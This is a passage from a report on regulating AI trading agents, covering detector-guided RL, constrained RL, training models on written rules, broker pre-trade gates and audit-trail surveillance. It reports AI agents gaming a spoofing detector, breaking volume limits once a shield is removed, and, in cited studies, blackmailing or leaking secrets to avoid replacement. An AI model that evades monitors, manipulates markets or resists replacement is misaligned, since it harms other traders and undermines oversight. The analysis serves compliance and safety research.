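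Suppose the agent has just sold its stock and can either cancel its remaining bids (*Q* = 3) or leave them in the book (*Q* = 2). Without the correction, it cancels 73% of the time. Now suppose cancelling would complete a suspicious sequence with a score of 0.9, while leaving the bids would score 0.1. The correction changes the values to 0.3 and 1.8, which lowers the chance of cancelling to 18%, so the agent will probably leave its bids where other traders can fill them.

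The table compares these agents with two fixed policies that Byrd wrote by hand. The last column gives the average daily loss of the fast traders, except for the one nearest the exchange, which Byrd reports separately.

| Agent | Detector score | Mean daily profit | Fast traders' mean daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest policy, written by hand | 0.000 | $517 | $1,654 |
| Spoofing policy, written by hand | 0.842 | $48,627 | $158,853 |
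| RL, unable to cancel | 0.000 | $405 | $1,776 |
| RL, unrestricted | 0.755 | $61,764 | $756,587 |
| RL, re-ranked actions | 0.043 | $21,871 | $83,964 |
| RL, shaped reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | $86,130 |

The corrected agents kept about a third of the unrestricted agent's profit. They also avoided its rare but enormous losses, which Byrd thinks occurred when deceptive bids were accidentally filled.

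Neither correction rules out suspicious trading. If a strategy earned $61,764 and every profit had a score of 0.755, shaping would still leave a reward of about $15,100, far more than the $405 from trading without cancellations. The score would have to exceed 0.993 for the reward to fall below $405. Re-ranking also leaves some chance of choosing an action with a score of 1, because the action's adjusted value is zero rather than minus infinity. As written, the re-ranking formula makes a suspicious action more likely if its *Q* is negative. For example, multiplying a *Q* of −2 by 0.1 raises it to −0.2.

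### When the detector defines the offense

Byrd explicitly equates spoofing with a high detector score. He used the same detector to guide and evaluate the corrected agents, so their low scores show only that they avoided behavior it recognizes. The fast traders' losses are a reason to doubt that the corrected agents stopped spoofing. The fast traders lost nearly 50 times as much to the corrected agents as to the agent that could not cancel orders, and about half as much as they lost to the hand-written spoofing policy. The corrected agents may have been placing large, honest bids to which the fast traders reacted badly, or they may have been misleading the fast traders in a way the detector missed.

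A mean score of 0.043 could come from sequences that all look slightly suspicious, or from one blatant case of spoofing in every 23 sequences. A better test would use a measure that was not used in training, as He and colleagues did with their shopping agent. An auditor could also apply the test of intent described earlier, which continues the agent's training with a guaranteed selling price.

The same weakness affects any agent trained against a detector, because training discourages only the conduct that the detector flags. Forbidden conduct that the detector misses remains as profitable as before, and the agent may drift toward it as other ways of making money lose their reward. The agent also learns to avoid lawful conduct that the detector flags. For example, a market maker trained with a detector whose training data included no market making might learn to stop withdrawing its bids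 when bad news arrives.

A detector's error rate on test data is a poor guide to how often this will happen. Byrd's detector missed one sequence in 16,900, but all the spoofing in the test came from variations on one script. An agent that gains by avoiding the detector will produce different sequences and repeat those that combine a high profit with a low score. Byrd cites earlier work in which a simulated spoofer learned to disguise its orders as market making.

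Byrd acknowledges that his method can inhibit only what the detector recognizes, and recommends using several detectors together. This helps if they make different mistakes, but detectors trained on the same scripted spoofer would probably miss much of the same misconduct. In *The Agentic Regulator*, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) later proposed libraries of compliance modules, each covering a particular regulation or jurisdiction. Firms could replace a module when a rule changed and use the modules to retrain their models through RL. Any module that supplied a reward would have to accurately assess new kinds of conduct that the agent might develop.

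### Keeping a limit apart from the reward

Reward shaping combines profit and compliance in one number, so a large enough profit can outweigh a breach. Constrained RL keeps them separate. The developer defines a cost for breaches and a limit *d*, and the training algorithm looks for the behavior that will

maximize the expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ *d*

A common way to solve this problem is to subtract λ × cost from the reward and adjust λ during training. The algorithm raises λ while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers λ when the agent is well within the limit, so the developer does not have to guess how large the penalty must be to outweigh the profit from a breach. However, the limit applies to an average, so an agent can satisfy it and still commit serious breaches on some days.

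In *Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits*, Borjigin and He (2025) applied this idea to an agent that had to sell 100,000 shares on two simulated exchanges within one trading day. The agent could account for at most 10% of the volume on each exchange in any minute, and it could not accept a price too far below the best bid or trade with itself. Borjigin and He wrote these rules as constraints, but instead of adjusting λ, they used fixed penalties in training and a "shield", a program that corrects each order before it reaches the exchange.

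If an exchange has recently traded 2,000 shares a minute and the agent tries to sell 300, the shield cuts the order to 200. If the best bid is $20.00, the price limit is 0.5%, and the agent would accept $19.60, the shield raises the agent's minimum price to $19.90. During training, the agent also lost reward in proportion to how far its original order exceeded a limit, even though the shield had corrected the order.

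Borjigin and He trained the agent on 4,000 simulated days and tested it on 100 more.

| | With the shield | RL agent without the shield | Equal slices all day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation shortfall | 2.15 bp | 2.05 bp | 2.80 bp |
| Largest share of a minute's volume | 9.8% | 15.3% | 10.0% |
| Breaches per day | 0 | 1.7 | 0 |

Obeying the limits cost 0.10 basis points, or $20 on a $2 million sale, and the difference was not statistically significant. Costs also varied less from day to day with the shield. Compliance became more expensive when Borjigin and He lowered the cap from 10% to 5% of volume, which raised the shortfall to about 3.5 basis points.

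The middle column shows that the penalties alone achieved little. That agent had also lost reward for breaches in training, but it still broke the limits when nothing stopped it. In another test, Borjigin and He switched off the shield partway through the day, and in one run the agent soon sold about 20% of a minute's volume. They describe the agent as exploiting its new freedom. A simpler explanation is that it had been proposing oversized orders all along and the shield had been cutting them down. Either way, an agent's compliance while a shield is on is poor evidence that it has learned the rule.

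The experiment provides no evidence about the ban on self-trading, because the agent only sold and could not have traded with itself. It also does not address spoofing, which has no simple measure like a share of volume. A developer could require the agent to keep its average score on Byrd's detector below 0.01. This would stop the agent from accepting a higher score in exchange for more profit, but the detector would still determine what counts as spoofing.

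### Training written principles into language models

Language models can learn from the text of a rule, which may reduce the need for a detector. AI companies already train their models on written principles in several ways.

In constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, a model compares possible answers using a list of principles, and its judgments become training labels. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), such methods use the principles only to produce these labels. The model being trained never sees the principles and has to infer them from many examples.

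Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its o-series of reasoning models, teaches a model the text of its rules. Developers put the relevant rules in the model's prompt and collect answers in which it reasons about them. They then delete the rules from the prompts and train the model on the questions, reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall and apply the rules without seeing them. Finally, they train the model further with reinforcement learning, using scores from a grading model that has access to the rules. For a trading agent, a training example might contain an instruction to sell 20,000 shares before noon, reasoning about why false bids would be unlawful, and a series of genuine sell orders.

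A model specification is a developer's description of how its models should behave. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing the Model Spec* that it planned to give its specification to the researchers and trainers who worked on human feedback, and to explore how far models could learn from it directly. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested one way of doing this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They first trained a model on synthetic documents that discuss its specification and the reasons behind it, then on examples of good behavior.

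One experiment illustrates the idea with two models trained on the same statements of preference, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One model had first been trained on documents that explained these preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a fondness for American culture. The first model later preferred cheaper options in art and transportation, while the second favored pro-American political positions. Examples alone are often consistent with several rules, and an explanation can determine which one the model learns. A trading agent trained only on examples of honest selling might learn not to deceive other traders, or it might merely learn never to place bids while selling.

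### How far trained principles carry over

A trained rule is useful only if the model follows it in situations its training did not include. Li and colleagues trained models on simple conversations and then tested them as agents handling a company's email. In the test, the agent discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing harm, for instance by leaking company secrets. Training on documents and examples together reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. A method based on deliberative alignment reduced it only to 48% and 14%, although with much more training data it nearly matched the combined training in one of the two models.

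Li and colleagues also compared specifications with the same five core rules. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions. In one model, this happened in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% when the specification added detailed subrules, and 2% when it added reasons. The legal definition of spoofing is open to the same kind of reinterpretation. An agent that has learned only the wording could reason that it does not "intend" to cancel its bids, since it will cancel only if its sale succeeds. This excuse is harder to make if the agent has also learned the reason for the ban, which is that other traders rely on visible orders as offers to trade.

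Anthropic's training results also suggest that it helps to include reasons in training examples. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI system declined an opportunity to misbehave. Although the examples closely resembled the test, the rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics and values, it fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users who faced ethical dilemmas themselves, did just as well.

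Kutasov and colleagues warn against training on situations that resemble the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, almost never committed blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Similarly, an agent trained on published spoofing cases could do well when tested on similar cases and still misbehave in different ones. Kutasov and colleagues also found that safety training in ordinary chat was not enough for agents that use tools, and that adding tool descriptions to the training conversations helped, even when the model had no use for the tools.

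OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result. It compares a model trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose to behave well with another trained on documents about AI systems that choose to behave badly. The two models differed on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, but after RL training in reasoning, they behaved about equally well in realistic agent tasks. The documents were mostly invented scenarios about other AI systems, not explanations of the model's own rules, and neither model was then trained on examples of good behavior. The result therefore does not contradict that of Li and colleagues, but it shows that training on documents about good conduct can have little effect on an agent's actions.

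In *Constitutional Midtraining* (2026), Cho, Tice and colleagues trained larger models on documents based on Anthropic's published principles for Claude. These models committed blackmail about 18 percentage points less often than a comparison model, even after further training on unrelated mathematics. At first, they were also better at resisting user pressure and resolving conflicts between values, but these advantages disappeared after ordinary fine-tuning. A trading agent that could profit from spoofing faces the same kind of conflict, because it has been instructed to make money and a rule prohibits one way of doing so. The purchasing agents described earlier were under similar pressure when they stopped following a regulation after an employee mentioned a deadline.

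None of these experiments involved trading, and most tested misconduct that is easy to recognize. A blackmail message almost always looks like blackmail, but spoofing consists of ordinary orders, so an agent trained to avoid it must also recognize when its plan amounts to spoofing. It is also unclear whether the training would survive later RL to make the agent more profitable. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements persisted through RL, but their RL did not reward trading profits.

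### Training on financial rules

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a language model on market-conduct rules and then measured whether it placed lawful orders. The regulatory simulation by Luo and colleagues supplied its rules in the prompt. Several projects have trained models on financial or other legal rules, but they tested what the models wrote rather than how they traded.

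In the closest work, *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognize conversations that violate Chinese financial regulations. They extracted prohibited conduct from 3,120 regulatory documents, grouped it into 35 types, and had a language model write improper requests for each type. For every improper request, they generated a proper one in similar words, such as "How to identify fabricated financial statements" for "How to fabricate financial statements". They measured performance by F1 score, which penalizes both missed violations and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. In judging answers, the trained model scored 85.4, while the best general-purpose model they tested, which was far larger, scored 64.1.

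Dou and colleagues' method of pairing cases would suit trading rules well. The spoofer and the market maker form such a pair, because their order records are identical but only one of them needs the 3,000 shares. But their model judges conversations, and only 58 of its 1,020 test cases concern market manipulation or violations in trading between banks. It could help block a customer's request for a spoofing strategy, but it would not help if the customer asked only for profit and the agent found the strategy itself.

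In *PolicyAlign*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models directly from the text of a policy. They generated requests that the policy forbids, let one copy of the model answer with the policy in its prompt, and trained another copy to respond in the same way without the policy. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average rate of unsafe answers on four general safety tests was 31.5% before training, 19.3% with the policy in the prompt, and 7.0% after training. The trained model also answered more harmless questions than the prompted one, though fewer than the original. Wu and colleagues report that the method also worked on financial policies, but there too they tested answers to requests, not trading.

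Other projects give an idea of how much material such training needs. *Safety Compliance* (2025) used 842 training cases for the EU's AI Act and 506 for its data protection law, all generated from the text of those laws. *Context Reasoner* (2025) combined regulations with legal cases and rewarded a model for reaching the right conclusion about compliance. According to *Advancing Financial Engineering with Foundation Models* (2025), a survey, the developers of two Chinese financial models, XuanYuan3 and Baichuan4-Finance, used RL to keep their output consistent with legal and financial norms. Judging by the case counts in *Safety Compliance*, a few hundred worked cases for a trading rule seem a realistic starting point, although nobody has shown that they would be enough to change how an agent trades.

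A simulator like Byrd's could provide the missing test. A developer could train a language model on the spoofing ban, its purpose and pairs of worked cases, then give it an order book in which spoofing is profitable and instruct it only to make a profit. The simulator should also include hedging tasks in which an honest trader needs to place large bids and later withdraw them, to check that the model hasn't merely learned to avoid cancelling orders.

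### What each approach needs

The methods depend on different materials, so the form of a rule largely determines which of them a developer can use.

| | Training against a detector | Constrained RL | Training on rule text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Labeled breaches and lawful trading that looks similar | A measurable cost and a limit | The rule, its reasons and worked cases |
| Suitable rules | Spoofing, layering | Volume caps, price limits, self-matches | Front-running, vague standards |
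| Main risk | The agent finds breaches that the detector misses | The measure leaves out part of what the rule forbids | The model knows the rule but does not apply it under pressure |
| Evidence from trading | Byrd's simulation | Borjigin and He's simulation | None |

Labeled breaches are the hardest of these materials to obtain, because regulators' files have the gaps described earlier and a simulator produces examples only of the strategies its designers thought of. Formal limits are exact and easy to obtain where they exist. Worked cases for language models take legal expertise to write, and experts disagree about some of them. Dou and colleagues' three experts initially agreed on 86.9% of labels and discarded 30 of the 1,050 test cases because they could not agree on a label.

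The approaches can also complement each other. A language model trained on the reasons for the spoofing ban could help label unusual order sequences for a detector, and a formal limit on the size of an agent's bids could reduce the damage from any spoofing the detector misses. But a trained agent adapts slowly to a new rule. If a broker lowers its volume cap from 10% to 5%, the agent may keep proposing orders suited to the old cap until the developer retrains and retests it.

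## Checks before an order reaches the market, and who must run them

A gate is a check that can reject an order before it reaches the market. The shield in Borjigin and He's simulation was similar, but it corrected bad orders instead of rejecting them. When a gate in a broker's own software enforces a volume cap, the broker can lower the cap within minutes for every agent, whatever its training or prompt. Gates suit rules that a program can test on a single order, and both American and European law already require firms to run some.

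### The Market Access Rule

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, usually called the Market Access Rule, in 2010. It binds brokers that can trade on an exchange or on an alternative trading system (a private market that matches orders), including those that give their customers access. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker must have controls reasonably designed to:

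- reject orders that would take a customer past a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- reject orders with a mistaken-looking price or size, and apparent duplicates;
- block orders that fail a legal requirement that applies before entry, or that are for securities the customer may not trade;
- admit only approved people and accounts;
- send surveillance staff immediate reports of executed trades.

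The rule sets no numerical limits, so the broker has to choose them. Limiting total spending is easy. If a customer has $5,000 and an agent sends six $1,000 orders at once, the broker has to add them up and reject the last, even though the customer could afford any one of them. Duplicate orders are harder to handle because some are intentional. An agent that receives no confirmation may send the same order again, and the broker should stop the second one. But a customer who told the agent to buy $100 of a stock whenever it falls by 2% in a day wants identical orders on different days. The broker could probably separate the two cases by rejecting only repeats that arrive within, say, ten seconds, though a retry sent after a minute would get through.

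Checks of this kind mostly miss spoofing, because a program cannot check intent when an order arrives. The broker's controls must still be designed to ensure compliance with all the rules that apply to market access, so firms look for manipulation in the trading record afterward. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists failings its examiners have found, including firms that did no such reviews.

For AI agents, the rule's most important requirement is that the broker keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". A broker may let a customer run some of the regulatory checks, but only if the customer is itself a registered broker with better information about whoever is ultimately trading. Even then, the first broker remains responsible. Retail customers do not qualify, nor do AI companies that are not registered brokers. The broker must enforce a limit itself even if a developer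 has trained its model to respect that limit reliably. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

Some of the failings FINRA lists would be easy to repeat with AI agents. Some firms relied on vendors' tools without understanding them, or exempted some types of order from their price checks. Others examined each control system separately and missed customers who sent too many messages in total across several connections. A customer who runs two agents could cause this last problem without knowing it.

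FINRA also distinguishes hard blocks, which stop an order, from soft blocks, which hold it until an employee decides whether to release it. It recommends that employees write down their reasons and that a supervisor review them. This process suits an institution's occasional unusual order, but it would be slow and expensive for a retail broker with 150,000 agentic accounts. An agent that treated the delay as a failure might also send the order again.

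The Market Access Rule applies to securities such as stocks and options, but not to ordinary futures or most crypto trading. A retail stock order that a wholesaler fills from its own inventory may never reach an exchange, so the broker's general duty to supervise matters more for those orders.

### The European version

The main European counterpart is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, which the United Kingdom kept after leaving the EU. It applies to investment firms that use algorithmic trading or give clients direct electronic access to a trading venue. Firms must check orders before submitting them. They must also have real-time alerts for disorderly trading and breaches of their own limits, and further controls on market and credit risk after each trade.

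Firms must also have a "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately on every venue. ESMA (2017) calls this essential, particularly when an algorithm is not behaving as expected. Just disconnecting an AI agent from an account stops new orders but may leave old ones in the book. If an agent has bids waiting in 20 stocks when the market starts to fall, a customer who disconnects it without cancelling the bids could end up buying all 20.

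RTS 6 also requires a firm to set clear methods for developing and testing an algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it. With a scripted algorithm, the firm knows when the code has changed. But an AI company may replace the model behind a customer's agent overnight, and neither the broker nor the customer would necessarily know whether the agent's trading had changed too. A firm that builds its own agent can avoid this by keeping to one model version and repeating its tests before each upgrade.

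### Supervision of algorithms and AI

FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each broker to have a reasonably designed system of supervision, tailored to its business. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-09*, published in 2015, suggests how to supervise trading algorithms. Firms should consider having someone other than the programmers test the code, starting with a small pilot, limiting the number of outgoing messages, and making it possible to disable an algorithm in very few steps. They should also keep old versions of the code and a short description of each strategy, so that compliance staff can understand its purpose without reading the code.

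These are suggestions, and FINRA warns that following them does not guarantee compliance. Most would still make sense for an LLM agent. The equivalent of an old code version is the model's version number together with the prompt, the list of tools and the data the model received. A pilot could mean a low funding limit for the first month. The short description is more difficult, because an agent told to build a portfolio from the news may have a different strategy each week, unlike a program that "buys $100 after a 2% fall". A supervisor could instead describe the limits of the agent's authority, such as which assets it may trade and how much it may lose.

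FINRA addressed language models directly in *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024). FINRA's rules are meant to be technology-neutral, and they apply whether a broker builds an AI tool or uses someone else's, including AI features in products it already has. In January 2026, FINRA published observations on AI agents in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*. Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026) reports that the observations identified a risk that agents would act beyond their intended scope and authority. Neither the notice nor the observations created new requirements. Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026) reports that, as of July, FINRA had not begun any rulemaking specific to AI but had indicated that firms should eventually expect some.

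The 2024 notice covers AI that a broker *uses*. Robinhood's in-app agents seem to qualify, because the broker chose the models and built them into its own product. When a customer connects an outside agent, however, the customer has chosen the AI and the broker supplies only the connection.

### Who answers for a customer's agent

Suppose a customer connects an agent and asks it to trade profitably, and the agent places layered orders in a small company's stock. The customer, the broker and the AI developer could each blame the other two.

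Robinhood's terms make customers responsible for their agents' trades, state that the customer assumes all risk, and disclaim responsibility for losses from the agent's decisions. Lawyers at Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, think this wording suggests that the customer is also responsible for any regulatory or criminal violations. But a contract between a broker and its customer can settle only which of them bears a loss. It cannot bind a regulator or release the broker from its own duties. The Market Access Rule in particular applies to any order the broker lets through to an exchange, regardless of who or what decided to place it.

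The broker's obligation to run gates is therefore fairly clear, but it is much less clear what else the law expects. On June 23, 2026, eight Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC 13 questions in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026). They noted that AI developers have operated largely outside securities regulation, and that brokers say in their disclosures that they do not control, supervise, monitor or audit customers' agents.

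The representatives asked whether a customer's choice of an outside agent changes any of the broker's obligations, such as supervision, record-keeping and best execution. They also asked what liability developers have and when a developer or an agent would have to register as a broker or investment adviser. They asked whether the SEC had required or recommended specific safeguards, including limits on funding, positions and order sizes, approval of trades, and transaction logs. Finally, they asked whether the SEC has enough authority to deal with the risks or needs new legislation.

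They asked for answers by July 31. A blog post, *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (2026), found no public reply as of August 13, and there still appears to have been none by early December. The SEC does not have to reply, because the letter is a request from members of the minority party and not a subpoena.

SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in May, according to the same post, that regulated firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy. That clearly covers an agent that a broker builds into its own app. It is less helpful when the broker provides the account, another company provides the model and the customer connects them, because any of the three might be said to have deployed the agent. The CFTC's staff wrote in December 2024 that existing requirements apply to AI, but LexBlog points out that they did not explain how offenses that require intent apply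 to autonomous systems. Neither ESMA nor the FCA appears to have specifically addressed retail customers' agents, and connecting one does not obviously make a broker subject to RTS 6.

The SEC's staff came closest to saying when a software provider is a broker in its April 13, 2026 statement on apps for trading crypto assets. Alston & Bird's *When Is a Crypto Interface a Broker?* (2026) explains that an app may fall outside the definition if it has no discretion and its users control the terms of each transaction. An app is more likely to be a broker if it steers users or has incentives tied to particular venues or assets. McDermott's *SEC staff issues statement on broker-dealer registration for crypto user interfaces* lists execution, order routing, discretion and custody as broker activities.

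The statement does not cover stocks, but its reasoning suggests a distinction between an agent that buys $100 of a named stock after a 2% fall, which leaves the important choices to the customer, and one that picks the stocks itself, which has a good deal of discretion. Calling the developer of a general-purpose model a broker because of that discretion would still be hard to justify, since the developer does not hold the customer's money or send the order to a venue, and may not know that the model is trading. A company that sells a specialized trading agent and earns more when customers trade more would have a weaker argument that it is not a broker.

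These parties also have different information. The broker sees the orders but usually not the conversation that led to them. The developer may see the conversation but not the customer's trades at another broker. The customer can see all of this but may not understand the orders. So it makes sense for the broker to enforce limits on orders, the developer to test how the model behaves under pressure, and the customer to set the budget and the goal. Current law does not clearly require the developer to run these tests.

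### Two Claude models behind a gate

TradeGauntlet, the simulator Nandi and colleagues used for their matched sessions, provides some of the most direct published experimental evidence on how gates affect LLM agents. Unlike ReguSim, it has an order book, and in some sessions large visible orders also moved the price.

The agents were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, with extended reasoning switched off. Every minute of a 12-minute session, the model received the order book, its own open orders, its trades and the reason for any rejection, and replied with new orders. It had one of two honest tasks, either to buy 40 lots cheaply (a lot is the simulator's unit of quantity) or to act as a market maker without ever holding or owing more than 30 lots. Half the prompts added a one-sentence reminder about conduct.

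Nandi and colleagues tested two gates that compare an agent's orders with the typical depth, meaning the quantity that other traders usually have waiting at the best bid and ask. The per-order gate rejects a limit order for more than twice the typical depth, an order that would put the agent at a third price level on the same side, and any order that would trade with one of the agent's own. It checks each order separately, so it would reject one order for 60 lots but accept six orders for ten lots each at the same price. To prevent such splitting, the aggregate gate also caps the agent's total on each side at twice the typical depth.

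A separate detector checked the trading afterward and flagged a self-match and three spoofing-like patterns in which the agent traded on one side of the book and soon canceled large or layered orders on the other.

Every alert across 1,680 sessions was for a self-match in the market-making task. The table shows that task's results without a gate and with the aggregate gate. A two-sided fill is a lot that the agent both bought and sold.

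| Model and prompt | Gate | Sessions with a self-match | Mean two-sided fills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, task only | None | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | None | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet, task only | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |
| Haiku, task only | None | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Haiku, with reminder | None | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
| Haiku, task only | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
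| Haiku, with reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |

Sonnet's self-matches look more like carelessness than manipulation. A market maker can easily make this mistake when the price rises, by entering a higher bid before cancelling an old offer that is now below it. Sonnet traded more than Haiku and tended to quote at several prices, which gave it more chances to trade with itself.

The reminder helped Sonnet without detectably reducing its overall trading. Haiku rarely self-matched even without it, and the reminder reduced Haiku's two-sided fills by 2.8 lots, about a fifth, with no detectable benefit. A developer who tested the reminder only on Sonnet would have seen almost no downside.

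Neither model triggered a spoofing alert in about 600 sessions without a gate. This is mildly encouraging, but the sessions were short, the tasks were legitimate, and the detector recognized only a few patterns. Nandi and colleagues also asked Sonnet to design order schedules that would profit from moving the price without setting off the detector. Sonnet refused in all 240 rounds, but the request described the scheme openly, so the refusals do not show whether it would recognize spoofing in a plan of its own.

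### What gates cost honest traders

Sonnet averaged 3.2 fewer two-sided lots per session with the aggregate gate than without a gate, a drop of about 15%. Preventing self-matches seems to account for little of this drop. Of the 89 orders the gate rejected, 63 would have put Sonnet at a third price level, 16 would have matched its own orders, and nine would have exceeded the cap on its total. A gate that rejected only self-matches would have prevented every alert in the study, probably with a much smaller drop in two-sided lots. The other limits may still be worth having, since they restrict conduct that these two models did not attempt but another agent might.

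Nandi and colleagues also ran honest trading scripts through the gates. Two executed a large order in parts, and two were market makers that displayed large quantities. The table shows the average change compared with trading without a gate, in a market where prices responded to visible orders about as strongly as they did in Microsoft's stock on one day in 2012.

| Script | Cap at twice the depth | Same cap plus a limit on cancellations | Cap equal to the depth |
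|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled execution, share of order filled | No change | No change | −20 points |
| Execution in slices, share of order filled | No change | No change | −8 points |
| Large market maker, volume | +1.7 lots | −5.7 lots | −60.2 lots |
| Patient market maker, volume | −23.3 lots | −23.3 lots | −74.5 lots |

The looser cap did not affect the two execution scripts, which most resemble a retail investor's agent. Halving the cap made both scripts leave more of their orders unfinished and blocked the two market makers almost entirely. A broker that chose the stricter cap because it sounded safer would fail to give some clients best execution.

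Lost volume is an imperfect measure of harm. The patient market maker lost 31% of its volume under the looser cap, but its profit did not detectably change, and it held smaller and therefore less risky positions.

The limit on cancellations, which caused the large market maker's 9% loss of volume, rejects new orders once an account has placed at least 20 orders in half an hour and canceled more than 90% of them. Like other tests based on cancellation rates, it would stop the honest market maker described earlier but not the spoofer. However, the simulator always lets an agent cancel. A gate that also blocked cancellations could leave the agent with orders it no longer wants while the market moves against it.

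The gate would stop the spoofer in the earlier example without anyone having to prove a motive, but it would also stop the market maker with an identical record from hedging. Other traders were bidding for 300 shares at the best price and offering 200, so the typical depth was 250 and the largest permitted order would be 500. Both accounts bid for 1,500 shares, so the gate would reject both bids. A broker could grant the market maker a higher limit after checking its business. Supervisors already make similar judgments about credit limits.

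### When zero alerts are guaranteed

The zeros in the first table are less impressive than they look. The detector raises one of its alerts when a group of canceled orders totals at least three times the depth, but the aggregate gate limits an agent's orders on one side to twice the depth. Nandi and colleagues prove that under these settings the detector can never raise that alert, whatever the agent intends.

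With a depth of 250 shares, the gate allows 500 on one side, and the detector needs 750 to report anything. Suppose an agent bids for 300 shares and then for another 200. The gate will reject any further bid, so the total can only fall as other traders fill the bids or the agent cancels them. When the agent sells on the other side of the book, it has at most 500 shares on display, and the detector reports nothing. The result is the same for an investor who wants the shares and a spoofer who plans to cancel the bids after the sale.

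The depth may change between the two orders, but this does not help the detector. Let *d* be the depth when the gate accepts the last order in the group, *D* the largest depth at which it accepted any of them, and *Q* the total still waiting when the agent makes its sale. Then

*Q* ≤ 2*d* ≤ 2*D* < 3*D*

The first step follows from the gate's limit, the second holds because *D* is the largest of the depths, and 3*D* is the detector's threshold. If the depth rises from 250 to 400 before the second order, the limit becomes 800 and the threshold 1,200. If it falls from 250 to 100, the limit becomes 200, so an agent that already has 300 shares waiting cannot add any, and the threshold for its orders stays at 750. Whenever the gate's multiple is smaller than the detector's, there can be none of these alerts.

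The guarantee depends on both programs measuring depth when the orders arrive. If the detector instead used depth at the time of the sale, an agent with 500 shares waiting could trigger an alert once depth fell to 100, because the threshold would then be only 300.

The aggregate gate rules out the detector's other alerts in the same way. It limits each order to twice the depth, so no order can reach the three times that triggers an alert. It lets an agent have orders waiting at only two prices, so the agent can't cancel orders at the three prices needed for another alert. It also prevents self-matches. An agent behind this gate would therefore have zero alerts whether it was honest, careless or determined to manipulate the market. Even without a gate, an agent may have no alerts only because the detector has gaps. Automated searches found order schedules that gained from moving the price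 without triggering any of the written detection rules.

A broker can still report zero alerts as evidence that its gate works, but to learn about the agent, it needs a record of what the agent tried to do. The gate rejected 16 self-matches, which shows that Sonnet kept making the mistake even though its alert count had fallen to zero. Not every rejection points to a mistake, since the 63 rejected orders at a third price level were probably ordinary quotes. It would be more telling if an agent read the reason for a rejection and then kept sending the same order or split it into pieces that pass.

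A developer can get better evidence in a simulator by having the gate record its decisions without enforcing them, so that the detector can check everything the agent tries to do. In a live market, a broker cannot switch off the checks it is legally required to run, but it can apply a second, stricter detector to the orders the gate accepts. If the gate is set at twice the depth, a detector set at one and a half times the depth could at least raise an alert, but it would also flag more honest traders.

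## Surveillance after the fact

Because gates mostly miss spoofing, brokers, exchanges and regulators also search the record of past orders for suspicious patterns.

### Who watches which orders

Each exchange monitors its own order book, and each broker monitors its own customers. If a trader places false bids through one broker and sells through another on a different exchange, no single exchange or broker can see the whole scheme. Regulators can follow such a trader in American stocks and options by using the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders from all brokers and exchanges. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, traces the database to the "Flash Crash" of May 6, 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices that regulators took months to analyze. The SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build the database in 2012, and they reported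 finishing it in July 2024.

According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), firms report when they receive, route, change, cancel or execute an order. Suppose an agent sends its broker an order to buy 1,000 shares, and the broker sends 600 to one exchange and 400 to another. Each firm reports the order under its own identifier. The consolidated audit trail (CAT) links these identifiers and gives them all one number. If the 600 shares are bought and the order for the other 400 is cancelled, an investigator can see that both came from the same instruction. Regulators can also use a code to follow one customer across brokers.

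Since January 2026 the CAT has not had to collect customers' names or addresses, so an investigator who finds a suspicious customer code has to ask the broker whose it is. An older request system, the "electronic blue sheets", supplies names but covers only executed trades, so it can't be used to find cancelled bids.

The CAT received 154 trillion events in 2024, or about 611 billion per trading day, more than ten times what its planners anticipated in 2016. They had expected it to cost about $56 million a year. The original budget for 2025 was over $248 million, and the budget for 2026, after cuts, is about $156 million.

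On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) database. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs and boost control*, reports that Congress would fund it and that brokers would send largely the same data directly to the SEC. The American Securities Association, a trade group that had called the CAT a "honeypot" of investors' information, welcomed the plan. Better Markets had urged the SEC in June not to dismantle the CAT any further. Comments are due by January 25, 2027.

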